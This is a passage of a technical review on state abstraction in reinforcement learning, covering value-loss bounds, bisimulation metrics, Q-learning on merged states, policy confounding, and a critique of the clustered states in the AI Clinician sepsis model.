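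A designer who knows only the rewards and transitions, and not the optimal Q-values, can instead merge states whose rewards differ by at most $\varepsilon$ and whose chances of reaching each abstract state differ by at most $\varepsilon$. For this rule, Abel and colleagues prove a weaker bound, in which $|S|$ is the number of ground states:

$$\text{value loss} \le \frac{2\varepsilon + 2\gamma\varepsilon(|S|-1)}{(1-\gamma)^3}$$

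With 100 states, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this comes to about 1,800, while the maximum is 10. The number of states matters because the rule allows a separate error of $\varepsilon$ for each abstract state, and these errors can add up.

Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, bound the reward an agent can lose by merging states. For episodes of $H$ steps, let $\eta_R$ be the largest difference in reward between merged states, and $\eta_P$ the largest sum of absolute differences in their transition probabilities to the abstract states. The agent loses at most a constant multiple of $H\eta_R + \tfrac{1}{2}H^2\eta_P$ per episode. If both differences are 0.01, this expression equals 0.6 for ten-step episodes and 51 for hundred-step episodes. They also prove that in some problems, every agent that acts through the abstraction loses an amount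 of this order, whatever learning method it uses.

### What the worst case leaves out

The designer can rely on a small bound of this kind under any weights and any behaviour policy, but a merge with a large bound may still be harmless. Abel and colleagues tested the Q-value rule at $\gamma = 0.95$. In the Taxi problem, raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.02 to 0.025 reduced the number of states without any loss of value, although the bound at 0.025 is already 20, the largest possible value.

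At larger tolerances, Taxi's value fell sharply. The paper's explanation is that the agent earns no reward once merging removes something it needs to reach the goal. In the random process, value declined smoothly as $\varepsilon$ grew, because many policies were nearly optimal. The formula doesn't reflect this difference, since it contains only $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$. The experiments don't provide a practical method either, because the team solved each problem before forming the groups.

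Van Roy (2006) shows in *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation* that a looser rule, which merges states with nearly equal optimal values, can lead to losses close to the maximum. The agent stores one value per group, but it still sees its true state and looks one step ahead to choose an action. In a simplified version of the paper's example, $\gamma = 0.99$ and the agent tries to minimise costs. In state 1, it stays put at no cost. In state 2, it can move to state 1 at no cost or stay at a cost of 0.9.

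The first group contains state 1 and many other states that each have a one-time cost of 0.01 and lead to state 1. The second contains state 2 and many other states that each have a one-time cost of −0.01 and lead to state 2. Within each group, the optimal values differ by only 0.01. But with equal weights, the many other states dominate the averages. The abstract model therefore treats the first group as having a cost of 0.01 at every step forever, a total of about 1, and the second as having a cost of −0.01 at every step, a total of about −1. From state 2, moving appears to cost 0.99 and staying appears to cost $0.9 - 0.99 = -0.09$. The agent therefore stays, at a total discounted cost of 90, when it could have had a total cost of 0.

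Weighting each state by how often the learned policy visits it would prevent this, because states 1 and 2 would then have nearly all the weight. Van Roy proves that such weights remove a factor of $2/(1-\gamma)$, or 200 in this example, from the bound. But the weights and the policy depend on each other. A consistent pair may not exist, and Van Roy knew of no algorithm guaranteed to find one for a broad class of problems.

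*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* includes a bound on the error in the predicted value of a given policy. This bound also weights errors by visits. As in the four-state task, a small error in predicted value does not guarantee a small value loss.

### Measuring how different two states are

A single tolerance for rewards and probabilities ignores where the transitions lead. Suppose two states differ by 0.01 in their chance of reaching some third state. This matters a great deal if the alternative is a disaster, and hardly at all if it is nearly as good. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, define a distance between states that takes this into account. With a common choice of constants, it is

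$$d(s,s') = \max_a \Big[(1-\gamma)\,|R(s,a) - R(s',a)| + \gamma\, W_d\big(T(\cdot \mid s,a),\, T(\cdot \mid s',a)\big)\Big]$$

If each distribution over next states is a pile of sand spread across those states, $W_d$ is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where moving a unit of sand from $u$ to $v$ takes $d(u,v)$ units of work. Because $d$ appears on both sides of its definition, one computes it by starting with all distances at zero and applying the formula repeatedly until the values settle. The distance between two states is zero exactly when they are bisimilar, and it changes smoothly as rewards and probabilities change.

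Suppose state $v$ gives a reward of 1 at every step and state $u$ gives 0 at every step, and neither state is ever left. Their distance satisfies $d(u,v) = (1-\gamma) + \gamma\, d(u,v)$, so it equals 1. State $s$ gives no reward and leads to $v$ with probability 0.50, otherwise to $u$. State $t$ is the same except that its probability is 0.51. Turning one next-state distribution into the other means moving 0.01 of probability over a distance of 1, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ the distance between $s$ and $t$ is 0.009.

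Ferns and colleagues prove that the optimal values of two states differ by at most $d(s,s')/(1-\gamma)$. Here, the values are 4.50 and 4.59, which differ by exactly this limit, 0.09. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends the idea to states that belong to different decision processes.

A designer can group states by picking a few seed states and assigning every state within distance $\varepsilon$ of a seed to that seed's group. The optimal value of a group in the averaged model then differs from the optimal value of any state in the group by at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. This result does not directly bound how much return the resulting policy loses.

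The transport cost is slow to compute, because each round solves a transport problem for every action and every pair of states. On a 5×5 grid, Ferns and colleagues compared it with a simpler distance that adds up differences in probability and ignores how far apart the destinations are. The simpler distance was between 100 and 10,000 times faster to compute. At high $\gamma$, though, it was of little use for choosing a level of detail, because the result jumped from no states merged to all states merged as the tolerance grew.

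Both distances also compare actions by name and use the largest difference, so a difference in one terrible action can keep two states separate. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* compares each action with its best match in the other state, which gives a tighter estimate.

### Coarse states when data are scarce

So far, the abstract model has been exact for its groups, but in practice the learner estimates it from data, and larger groups supply more data per estimate. Suppose an agent faces ten states equally often and chooses between two actions, A and B, each of which ends the episode. B's average reward is 0.2 higher than A's in nine of the states and 0.2 lower in the tenth. For each action in each state, the reward has a standard deviation of 1. The agent tries each action equally often in each state, then picks the action with the higher observed average, either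 separately for each state or once for all ten.

| Trials of each action in each state | Average loss, states separate | Average loss, states merged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.041 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 0.020 |

With 10 trials, the separate averages are so noisy that the agent picks the wrong action in about a third of the states. Merging loses 0.2 in the tenth state whenever the agent picks B, but makes it much easier to identify B as the better choice overall. With 100 trials, noise is no longer the main problem, and more data cannot remove the merged agent's loss in the tenth state.

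Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015), in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this trade-off. With rewards between 0 and 1, the value loss is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

$$\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left[\underbrace{\epsilon_R + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)}}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|X||A|}{\delta}}}_{\text{estimation}}\right]$$

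Here $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_T$ measure how far a ground state's rewards and transitions can differ from its group's average. $|X|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of abstract states and actions, and $n$ is the number of samples for the least-sampled abstract state-action pair. If a designer splits every group into ten equally visited parts, $n$ falls tenfold and the estimation term grows slightly more than threefold.

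The formula is more useful for comparing abstractions than for predicting a loss. For a perfect abstraction with 10 states and 2 actions, at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 95 per cent confidence, every state-action pair needs about 134,000 samples before the bound drops below the maximum possible loss of 10.

The approximation term is usually unknown, so Jiang and colleagues propose a test for choosing between a coarse abstraction and a refinement of it. The designer computes Q-values in the coarse model, then updates them once using the rewards and transitions estimated for the fine model. If the largest change exceeds twice the fine model's estimation term, the designer adopts the fine abstraction. Otherwise, the designer keeps the coarse one. The resulting guarantee is within a factor of order $1/(1-\gamma)$ of the better candidate's. For a longer series of refinements, the designer repeats the test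 from coarse to fine.

In the four-state task with equal weights, the value of solid at X=1 is 1.5 in the coarse model, while in the fine model it is 3 in one ground state and 0 in the other. With enough data, the test would detect this difference of 1.5 and restore Y. But the test needs samples of every action in every ground state, and the deployed policy's records contain none from (X=1, Y=1).

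*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* applies the same trade-off during learning. It bounds the error in the learned values by the sum of a learning error and an abstraction error, divided by $1-\gamma$. The learning error is how much the values would still change under another update in the abstract model. The method starts with a coarse abstraction and refines it once the learning error falls below the abstraction error, since further learning at the same level can then remove only the smaller of the two errors.

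*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* gives another reason to use a coarse representation, even when training data are plentiful. In its main example, an agent on an infinite grid observes only whether its last move took it closer to a goal or farther away. The agent starts within three steps of the goal in training and much farther away in testing. A table indexed by position or full history would have no entries for most of what the agent encounters in testing. With eight abstract states, one for each direction of movement, the agent can find the goal in near-optimal time from any distance.

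Kandemir and Çelikok prove that an agent that scores each candidate abstraction by how well it predicts its own next abstract state can keep a bad abstraction forever, with a total loss that grows in proportion to the number of episodes. For example, an abstraction that puts every state in a single group gets a perfect score, because its next label is always the same. Scoring all candidates by how well they predict value avoids this problem in their analysis, which assumes that one of the candidates is exact.

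### When a finer description does worse

With unlimited data, it seems that a finer abstraction could only help. Poker researchers long expected larger simplified games to produce stronger strategies. They solved each simplified game for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. In *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) tested this expectation in Leduc Hold'em, a poker game with two jacks, two queens and two kings that is small enough to solve exactly.

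Each player has one private card, and both share one community card. The abstractions below reveal only whether the community card matches the private one, and some also treat jacks and queens as the same card. Exploitability is how much more a strategy can lose to a perfect opponent in the full game than an equilibrium strategy can, measured in thousandths of a small bet per hand.

| Player's view of the private card | Opponent's view | Exploitability |
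|---|---|---|
| Jack and queen merged | Jack and queen merged | 272.2 |
| Jack and queen merged | All three ranks | 274.1 |
| All three ranks | All three ranks | 359.9 |
| Jack and queen merged | Full game | 69.0 |
| All three ranks | Full game | 55.2 |

Letting both players tell jacks from queens made the player's strategy about a third more exploitable. The simplified games have several equilibria, but even the least exploitable equilibrium of the finer game was exploitable by 357.7, so the choice of equilibrium does not explain the result. In a version without betting limits, exploitability also rose, from 238.0 when both players could bet only all their chips to 373.3 when they could also bet the size of the pot. With four bet sizes it fell to 94.0, so refinement can reduce exploitability overall even if some steps increase it.

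Waugh and colleagues explain the mechanism with a much smaller game. A player can choose A or B, and the opponent's options include $c$ and $d$. A gives the player 8 against $c$ and 0 against $d$, while B gives 5 against $c$ and 6 against $d$. Suppose the simplified game allows the opponent only $c$. If the player has only B, the solution is B, and the player never gets less than 5 in the full game. Adding A changes the solution to A, because 8 is more than 5, but this exploits a weakness that the opponent has only in the simplified game. In the full game, the opponent answers A with $d$ and the player gets 0.

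Refinement never makes the player's strategy worse when the simplified game leaves the opponent unrestricted, as in the last two rows of the table. The solver then finds the player's expressible strategy that does best in the full game, and adding options cannot make the best one worse. However, solving a game with even one unrestricted player is usually infeasible at the scale of real poker.

The same failure can occur without an opponent. In an extended version of the four-state task, half the episodes start in a new state Z, where solid gives a reward of 2, dashed gives 0, and either action ends the episode. The designer again deletes Y and also merges Z with X=0. In the merged starting state, solid is better by 2 in half the cases, and dashed appears better by 1 in the other half. Solid is therefore optimal in the abstract model, and its total reward is 3 from X=0 and 2 from Z, an average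 of 2.5.

Now the designer refines the abstraction by separating Z from X=0. The agent still takes solid in Z, but at X=0 it goes back to dashed, which has the higher value in the model but earns 2. The average falls from 2.5 to 2, even though the refined abstraction can still represent the better policy. The error from merging Z with X=0 had cancelled the error from deleting Y, so removing the first error let the second affect the policy again.

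## Building the simplified model from data

An abstraction determines which ground states share a label, but not how much weight each state gets in the simplified model. When a team estimates that model from records, the weights usually come from the population and behaviour policy that produced the records, rather than from anyone's deliberate choice.

### One abstraction, two recommendations

Suppose a learner cannot tell two ground states apart. Action $a$ gives a reward of 10 in the first state and 0 in the second, action $b$ gives 4 in both, and either action ends the episode. If a share $w$ of the data comes from the first state, the estimated value in the model is $10w$ for $a$ and 4 for $b$, so $a$ is optimal in the model only when $w$ is above 0.4. If the share is 50 per cent, $a$ is worth 5 and is optimal, but if it is 30 per cent, $a$ is worth only 3 and $b$ is optimal instead.

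Each recommendation is the best expressible policy for the population its sample came from, but it earns less than the best expressible policy when applied to the other population. A policy learned at 50 per cent earns 3 per case where the true share is 30 per cent, although $b$ would have earned 4. A policy learned at 30 per cent earns 4 where the true share is 50 per cent, although 5 was possible. A policy that could depend on the state would earn 7 at 50 per cent and 5.8 at 30 per cent, and choosing it would not require knowing the share in either population.

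More data help with only part of this problem. If a team tries action $a$ 20 times in the 50 per cent population, there is about a 13 per cent chance that fewer than 8 trials fall in the first state. If that happens, $b$ is optimal in the resulting model. A larger sample makes this mistake rare, but it doesn't show how common the first state is in a different population.

Records often span several policies, because a learner changes its policy as it learns or an organisation revises its rules. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, treats such a sequence as a single behaviour policy that varies over time. Under mild conditions, the transition frequencies in the pooled records approach a model whose weights are averaged over all the periods. If half the trials of $a$ come from a period with a share of 50 per cent and half from one with 30 per cent, $w$ is 0.4 and the two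 actions tie, although their values were not close in either period.

### When each action has its own weights

Abel's construction gives each ground state one weight for all actions. A model built from data can give the same ground state a different weight for each action, because $a$ may have been tried in different ground states than $b$. This happens when the person or program that chose the actions could see something the learner cannot.

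Suppose the first state makes up 30 per cent of cases, and an experienced operator can usually recognise it. The operator takes $a$ in 90 per cent of first-state cases and in 10 per cent of second-state cases. Out of 100 cases, the records then contain 27 trials of $a$ in the first state and 7 in the second, with an average reward of about 7.9. The average reward for $b$ is 4. In a model built from these averages, the optimal policy is to take $a$ in every case, with a predicted reward of 7.9 per case. The actual average reward under that policy is 3, compared with 4 for always taking $b$ and about 5.3 for the operator's choices.

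Action-specific weights can even reverse a comparison between two actions that has the same result in every ground state. In a counterexample by Hutter, action $\alpha$ pays 1/6 in state 0 and 1 in state 1, while $\beta$ pays 0 in state 0 and 1/2 in state 1. With $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts, so $\alpha$ is better in both states. But $\alpha$ always leads to state 0, while $\beta$ leads to either state with equal chance. A policy that always takes $\alpha$ therefore takes it almost always in state 0 and averages a reward of 1/6, while a policy that always takes $\beta$ takes it in state 1 half the time and averages 1/4.

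After merging, $\beta$ therefore looks better, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Over many steps $\beta$ does earn more, because it gives access to state 1, but the merged model attributes this later benefit to the current step. The example works for any $\gamma$ below 0.4, and Hutter reports that other examples work for every $\gamma$ below 1.

### How merging breaks the Markov property

The weights can be correct on average and still be wrong at a particular moment. Allen, Parikh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show this with four ground states and two actions, $a_0$ and $a_1$. The abstraction merges two of the states into an abstract state B and keeps state A and one other state separate.

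A policy that picks its actions at random spends equal time in the two merged states, so each has a weight of 0.5. In the resulting model, $a_0$ leads from B to A with probability 0.5. But an agent that has just reached B from A by taking $a_1$ is always in the merged state from which $a_0$ leads back to A, so for that agent the probability is 1.

No fixed length of memory restores the Markov property, because the agent can stay in B by repeating $a_1$ any number of times. After $N$ repetitions, the effect of $a_0$ still depends on where the agent was $N+1$ steps ago. Adding the previous step to the state therefore makes the effect of $a_0$ predictable only straight after the agent enters B. More generally, an agent that remembers its last $k$ steps can repeat $a_1$ until its memory contains only B and $a_1$, regardless of how it entered B.

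Designers often use a window of recent observations as the state. In frame stacking, for example, the learner might receive the last four screens of an Atari game as one state, which is usually enough to show how objects are moving. Xu, Maasch and Gan (2026) explain in *From Causal Graphs to Markovian States* that this works well when the relevant past is short and its length is known. A window that is too short loses information, and making it longer than necessary multiplies the number of states. With ten possible observations per step, a four-step window already has 10,000 states.

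In some problems, a longer window steadily helps. *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs* (2021) proves bounds on the loss that shrink exponentially with the length of the window, as long as new observations gradually remove the influence of the distant past. That condition fails in the four-state example, because the agent learns nothing new while it repeats $a_1$. A random policy takes $a_1$ ten times in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts, so a ten-step window would look nearly perfect on its data. But a learned policy that waits in B by repeating $a_1$ could, on every visit, reach histories that the window doesn't distinguish.

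A memory that the agent updates can succeed where a window fails. Here, the transitions are deterministic, so an agent that knows them can work out its ground state on entering B and track it from then on. In general, Allen and colleagues explain, the fixed weights must be replaced by a belief, which gives the probability of each ground state given the entire history. Learning with beliefs is hard, so they instead train an encoder to produce states that are Markov.

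Samples that depend on the past also carry less information than the same number of independent samples. *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* (2022) deals with this dependence. Suppose that in the problem with rewards of 10 and 4, the ground state changes only once a month. A thousand trials of $a$ within one month all yield 10 or all yield 0, so they give no more information about $w$ than a single trial. An error bound that counts them as a thousand independent samples would be far too small.

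### What Q-learning converges to

Q-learning solves the same kind of weighted model without building it explicitly. The proof by Singh and colleagues requires a behaviour policy that stays fixed, gives every action some chance in every state, and has stable long-run shares of time in the ground states. The table then converges to the solution of

$$Q(x,a) = \sum_{s \in x} P(s \mid x,a)\left[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{x'} T(x' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(x',a')\right]$$

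Here $P(s \mid x,a)$ is the fraction of trials of action $a$ in abstract state $x$ where the ground state was $s$, and $T(x' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of reaching abstract state $x'$ from ground state $s$ after action $a$.

Later theorems cover more general processes under similar assumptions. *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (2023) does not require the process to have reached its long-run behaviour when learning starts. One convergence theorem in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (2026) still assumes that the hidden state settles into a single long-run distribution during exploration.

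Two results identify cases where the limit is useful. According to *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments* (2022), the limit is close to the true optimal Q-values if the learner's state and action predict the next observation nearly as well as the full history does. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves convergence when the optimal Q-values depend only on the abstract state, even if the transitions depend on the full history.

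Outside such cases, the learned policy can be the worst one available. In the earlier two-state problem by Singh and colleagues, A pays $R$ in the first state and $-R$ in the second, B does the reverse, and the agent changes state only when it receives $R$. Suppose the behaviour policy takes A with probability $p$, strictly between 0 and 1. The agent leaves the first state with probability $p$ and the second with probability $1-p$, so in the long run it spends a share $1-p$ of its time in the first state and $p$ in the second. The average rewards are

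$$\text{A: } (1-p)R - pR = (1-2p)R, \qquad \text{B: } (2p-1)R$$

Both actions lead back to the same abstract state, so Q-learning compares them only by these averages and selects whichever action the behaviour policy takes less often. At $p = 0.6$, with $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the table gives always taking B a value of 2, but that policy actually earns at most $-8$. If the team then gathers new data mostly under B, A will have the higher estimated value, and each further round of refitting can reverse the choice again.

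The same calculation explains why a fair coin beats both deterministic policies in this problem. A policy that takes A with probability $p$ earns, on average per step,

$$p(1-2p)R + (1-p)(2p-1)R = -(1-2p)^2 R$$

This is $-R$ for either deterministic policy and 0 for a fair coin. In an ordinary MDP, the value of choosing at random in a state is an average of the Q-values, so it cannot exceed the highest one. On merged states, the policy also changes the weights on the ground states. An agent that commits to one action gets stuck in the ground state where that action fails, and flipping a coin prevents this.

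Because a policy affects both the values and the weights, Singh and colleagues recommend judging policies by average reward per step, which does not depend on the starting state in the problems they study. But *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites a proof by Michael Littman that finding the best policy without memory is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. The paper also notes that Sarsa($\lambda$), a relative of Q-learning that relies more on the rewards it actually receives, often does well in practice.

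### Regularities that the policy creates

A neural network can learn to ignore some of its input variables, so the abstraction may change during training. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) shows that an agent's own policy can make a necessary variable look redundant. The paper calls this policy confounding.

In one maze task, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the entrance and has to reach the goal of the same colour at the other end. The reward is 1 for the right goal, -1 for the wrong one, and -0.1 for each step. The agent always sees its location but sees the signal only at the start. Once it has learned to take an upper path after green and a lower path after purple, its location reveals which signal it saw. The agent's network can then discard the signal without losing any reward, as long as the agent keeps to those paths.

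The team tested this by adding ice that pushes the agent from one path to the other. Agents trained with PPO, a common method that learns only from data from its current policy, could no longer choose the correct goal. The agent could have reached each location along the way in the original maze, but the location no longer carries the information the network relied on.

The formal definition compares two ways of arriving at a label. In the first, the agent reaches it by following its policy $\pi$. In the second, written with "do", somebody places the agent in any ground state with that label, including states that the policy never visits. The policy confounds the representation if, for some state and action,

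$$R^\pi(\phi(s),a) \neq R^\pi(\text{do}(\phi(s)),a)$$

or if the same mismatch occurs in the transitions. At the green goal, the reward is always 1 under the optimal policy, but it can be 1 or $-1$ if somebody places the agent there. On data from the optimal policy, location alone predicts every reward and transition after the first step, so a test of the Markov property on those data would pass.

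*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) shows how the weights change in another task. An agent starts near one end of a corridor, where it has to collect a key before opening a door at the other end. Suppose the representation keeps only the agent's location. In the cell next to the door, an agent that moves at random has the key 83.2 per cent of the time. If it takes the optimal action 90 per cent of the time, this rises to 99.9 per cent.

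With those weights, moving towards the door looks excellent, but it is worth 1 with the key and 0 without it. If the agent starts next to the door without the key, it should go back, which is worth 0.759 under the 90 per cent policy. As the policy improves, the data contain fewer cases that show going back is better.

Data from a wider range of policies can help. Suau and colleagues compared PPO with DQN, a neural version of Q-learning that learns from a store of older experience. In three small tasks, PPO's reward in the altered environments rose and then fell as its policy settled on one route. DQN stayed optimal with a large store. In the maze, it kept doing well when it stored the last 100,000 steps but got worse when it stored only the last 10,000. Continuing to explore in 10 per cent of steps prevented the decline even with the smaller store. For PPO, taking random actions in 20 per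 cent of steps prevented the decline in the maze but not in the corridor.

Another partial remedy is to change the score that policy gradient methods use to adjust the probability of an action. If the score is the Q-value, moving to the door without the key scores 0 and doesn't change the policy. The remedy instead uses the advantage, which is the Q-value minus the average value of the abstract state. Under the random policy, moving to the door has an advantage of 0.305 with the key and $-0.695$ without it. Under the 90 per cent policy, these become 0.006 and $-0.994$, so each rare failure affects the policy far more than each routine success.

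In the same three tasks, Suau found that agents trained on advantages also did well in the altered environments, while agents trained on Q-values did badly. Rescaling the advantages within each batch removed the benefit in the corridor. Most PPO implementations rescale this way, which may explain why PPO failed in the earlier experiments. Training on advantages also requires some failures in the data, and a policy that never deviates produces none. Suau does not claim that the method guarantees a sound representation or that the result carries over to complex tasks.

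### Markov states and optimal policies are separate matters

A representation can be Markov under every policy and still rule out the optimal policy. This happens in the earlier two-state example, with rewards of 10, 0 and 4, if the task continues and the environment independently draws one of the two states with equal probability at every step. Merging the states leaves a single abstract state. The merged process is Markov because the history doesn't help predict the current draw. For any policy that acts on the merged state, $w$ is 0.5, and the model's values of 5 per step for $a$ and 4 for $b$ are correct.

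The best expressible policy always takes $a$ and earns 5 per step. A learner that could see the draw would take $a$ in the first state and $b$ in the second, and earn $\tfrac{1}{2}(10 + 4) = 7$. A longer memory, more data or better weights cannot recover the difference of 2, because none of them reveals the current draw. Bisimulation would have ruled out this merge, because the two ground states have different rewards.

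Conversely, an abstraction can keep the optimum without being Markov. Hutter gives an example with four ground states in two groups, in which actions have no effect. One state in the first group gives no reward and always leads to the second group. The other gives a reward of $\gamma/(2(1+\gamma))$ and leads to the second group half the time and to the first state the other half. At $\gamma = 0.9$, this reward is about 0.24, which exactly offsets the slower exit, so both states have a value of 4.74. Both states in the second group have a value of 5.26.

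The merged process is not Markov, because an agent that has just spent two steps in the first group must leave it, while one that has just arrived may stay. The abstract model still gives the correct value for every ground state, whatever the weights.

That example involves no decisions, but Hutter also covers problems that do. Planning on groups with equal optimal Q-values, or with the same best action and value, still gives an optimal policy even if the ground process is not an MDP and the next observation depends on the entire history. The bound that Abel and colleagues later proved for nearly equal optimal Q-values in MDPs also holds in this wider setting.

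This permits a great deal of merging. A designer who knew the optimal Q-values could round them to a grid and group all histories with the same rounded values. With rewards between 0 and 1, a table that guarantees a loss of at most $\varepsilon'$ then needs no more than

$$\left(\frac{3}{\varepsilon'(1-\gamma)^3}\right)^{|A|}$$

states, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. For two actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a loss of at most 1 out of a possible 10, this is 9 million. The number is large, but it does not depend on how complicated the original process is. Since forming these groups takes the optimal Q-values, the result is mainly a reason to search for groups that preserve value and not to insist on groups that are Markov.

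Xu and colleagues therefore require that a valid state be Markov and that its best actions match those based on the full window of observations. A test of the Markov property alone would accept the merge that loses 2 per step and reject Hutter's, which loses nothing.

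## Clustering patients' states in sepsis treatment

In the examples so far, one could calculate the best policy and therefore how much reward each merge loses, but in medicine nobody knows the best policy. Sepsis, life-threatening organ failure that results from infection, is a well-documented case. Intensive care doctors support blood pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give and when. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a dosing policy learned from hospital records. The system, called the AI Clinician, sorts patients' states into 750 clusters and recommends one dose of each treatment per cluster.

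### From bedside records to a policy

Komorowski and colleagues used 17,083 intensive-care admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital. They described each patient with 48 variables, including age, earlier illnesses, vital signs, laboratory values, and the fluids and vasopressors already received. This first step treats patients as identical if they differ only in something outside the list. They acknowledge that the data capture only part of a patient's condition.

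They then divided up to 72 hours of data around the onset of sepsis into 4-hour windows, averaging some measurements, such as heart rate, and summing others, such as urine output. A patient whose blood pressure falls steadily from 80 to 50 within a window has the same average, 65, as one whose pressure rises from 50 to 80. They filled in missing measurements by carrying the last value forward for a limited time or estimating from similar records, so the resulting data don't distinguish real readings from filled-in ones. Laboratory values are recorded at the time the blood was drawn, although doctors see the results later. Delaying the results of slow tests by four hours in a second database hardly changed the policy's estimated value.

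The next step was to rescale the variables and group all the windows into 750 clusters with k-means, a standard clustering method. Two more states represent death and discharge. A patient's cluster depends only on the current window, so patients with similar current measurements share a cluster even if their earlier measurements differed.

The team also merged actions. For each window, they recorded the total volume of fluid and the highest vasopressor dose, and divided each into five levels, one for zero and one for each quartile of the nonzero doses that doctors gave. This makes 25 combinations. The top fluid level covers everything above 530 millilitres, so 600 millilitres and 3 litres count as the same action. The actions exclude antibiotics, ventilation and all other treatments. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and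 colleagues, 2018) shows how leaving out treatments can distort a policy. When intubation was the only treatment the learner could choose, it recommended intubation noticeably more often than doctors did. The excess disappeared once the learner could also choose fluids and vasopressors.

The reward is +100 at the end of the record if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies, with a discount factor of 0.99 per window. A survivor with lasting organ damage therefore counts the same as one who recovers fully.

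Komorowski and colleagues estimated the transition probabilities by counting transitions, and dropped any that occurred fewer than five times to keep the policy close to ordinary practice. This rule can also remove rare outcomes of a common treatment. If a dose led from one cluster to another 96 times and to death 4 times, the model would omit the deaths. The researchers then used policy iteration on the remaining transitions to find the optimal policy for the abstract model.

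The team repeated this procedure 500 times, each time with a new clustering of a random 80 per cent of the admissions. They estimated each policy's value on the other 20 per cent and kept the policy whose estimate had the highest lower confidence bound. The final clusters were therefore chosen because their policy scored best, and no separate test showed that they grouped the right patients together. On a second database of 79,073 admissions, the chosen policy recommended less fluid on average than doctors gave. It recommended vasopressors 30 per cent of the time, while doctors gave them 17 per cent of the time.

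### What k-means minimises

K-means looks for clusters that make the following sum small:

$$\sum_i \lVert z_i - \mu_{c(i)} \rVert^2$$

Here $z_i$ is the list of rescaled measurements in window $i$, and $\mu_{c(i)}$ is the centre of the cluster that contains the window. The method starts from randomly chosen centres. It assigns each window to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its windows, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. Different starting points can lead to different clusters.

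The formula contains neither the patient's next state nor the outcome, so the clusters k-means produces need not satisfy the conditions for any of the five classes of abstraction described earlier. Suppose two patients differ by two standard deviations in blood pressure and are otherwise identical, so their squared distance is 4. Two other patients have the same blood pressure but differ by half a standard deviation in each of the other 47 variables, which gives a squared distance of $47 \times 0.25 = 11.75$. K-means treats the first pair as much more alike, even if blood pressure determines the right treatment and the other differences are irrelevant to it.

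Patients with similar measurements often have similar prospects. If outcomes change smoothly with the measurements, small enough clusters will contain only patients with nearly equal prospects. But small clusters need a lot of data. The AI Clinician's training set has 13,666 admissions of about 14 windows each, or roughly 255 windows per cluster and 10 for each dose combination in a cluster. The team chose the number of clusters using statistical criteria that balance how well the clusters fit the measurements against how many there are, and avoided using more than 1,000 because many would have been nearly empty.

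Some recommendations rest on very few cases. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), a reply to critics, reports that doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5 per cent of the time in 513 of the 750 clusters. In the other 237, they had chosen it at most 5 per cent of the time, or in about 13 windows at most in a cluster of average size.

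Merging patients of different severity can also make a helpful drug look harmful, which is another case of Simpson's paradox. Suppose half the patients in a cluster are mildly ill and half are severely ill. Without the drug, 10 per cent of the mild cases and 40 per cent of the severe cases die, and the drug lowers both figures by 5 percentage points. Doctors can tell the two groups apart, and give the drug to 20 per cent of the mild cases and 80 per cent of the severe ones. In the records, 29 per cent of treated patients die, compared with 16 per cent of untreated patients. A policy learned from these records with only the cluster as the state would therefore withhold the drug.

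Gottesman and colleagues found that policies learned from sepsis records tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Their explanation is that nearly all these patients receive aggressive treatment and many die, so minimal treatment, which doctors almost never tried, can look better.

### Two checks that poor clusters can pass

Komorowski and colleagues tested whether their clusters were Markov by measuring how long patients stayed in each one. In a Markov process, the chance of leaving a state doesn't depend on the time already spent there, and the data fitted this pattern well in virtually all clusters. But if improving patients left a cluster for recovery and worsening patients left it at the same rate for a more dangerous state, the lengths of stay would still fit the pattern perfectly, even though a patient's earlier course would predict where they went next.

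In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues add a simulation of 2.5 million patients treated as doctors had treated the real ones. Simulated mortality was 22.47 per cent, compared with 22.5 per cent in the data, and the average stay was 14.51 windows, compared with 14.42.

A model with only one cluster would also pass this test. It would give each window a probability of $0.225/14.42 \approx 0.016$ of ending in death and $0.775/14.42 \approx 0.054$ of ending in discharge. Simulated stays would last 14.42 windows on average, and 22.5 per cent would end in death. Any model that keeps all its transition counts and starts its patients where the real ones started will reproduce the average results of the policy behind the data, whatever clusters it uses. The agreement is therefore not evidence that the model can predict the results of a policy that treats patients differently.

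### Changing the variables

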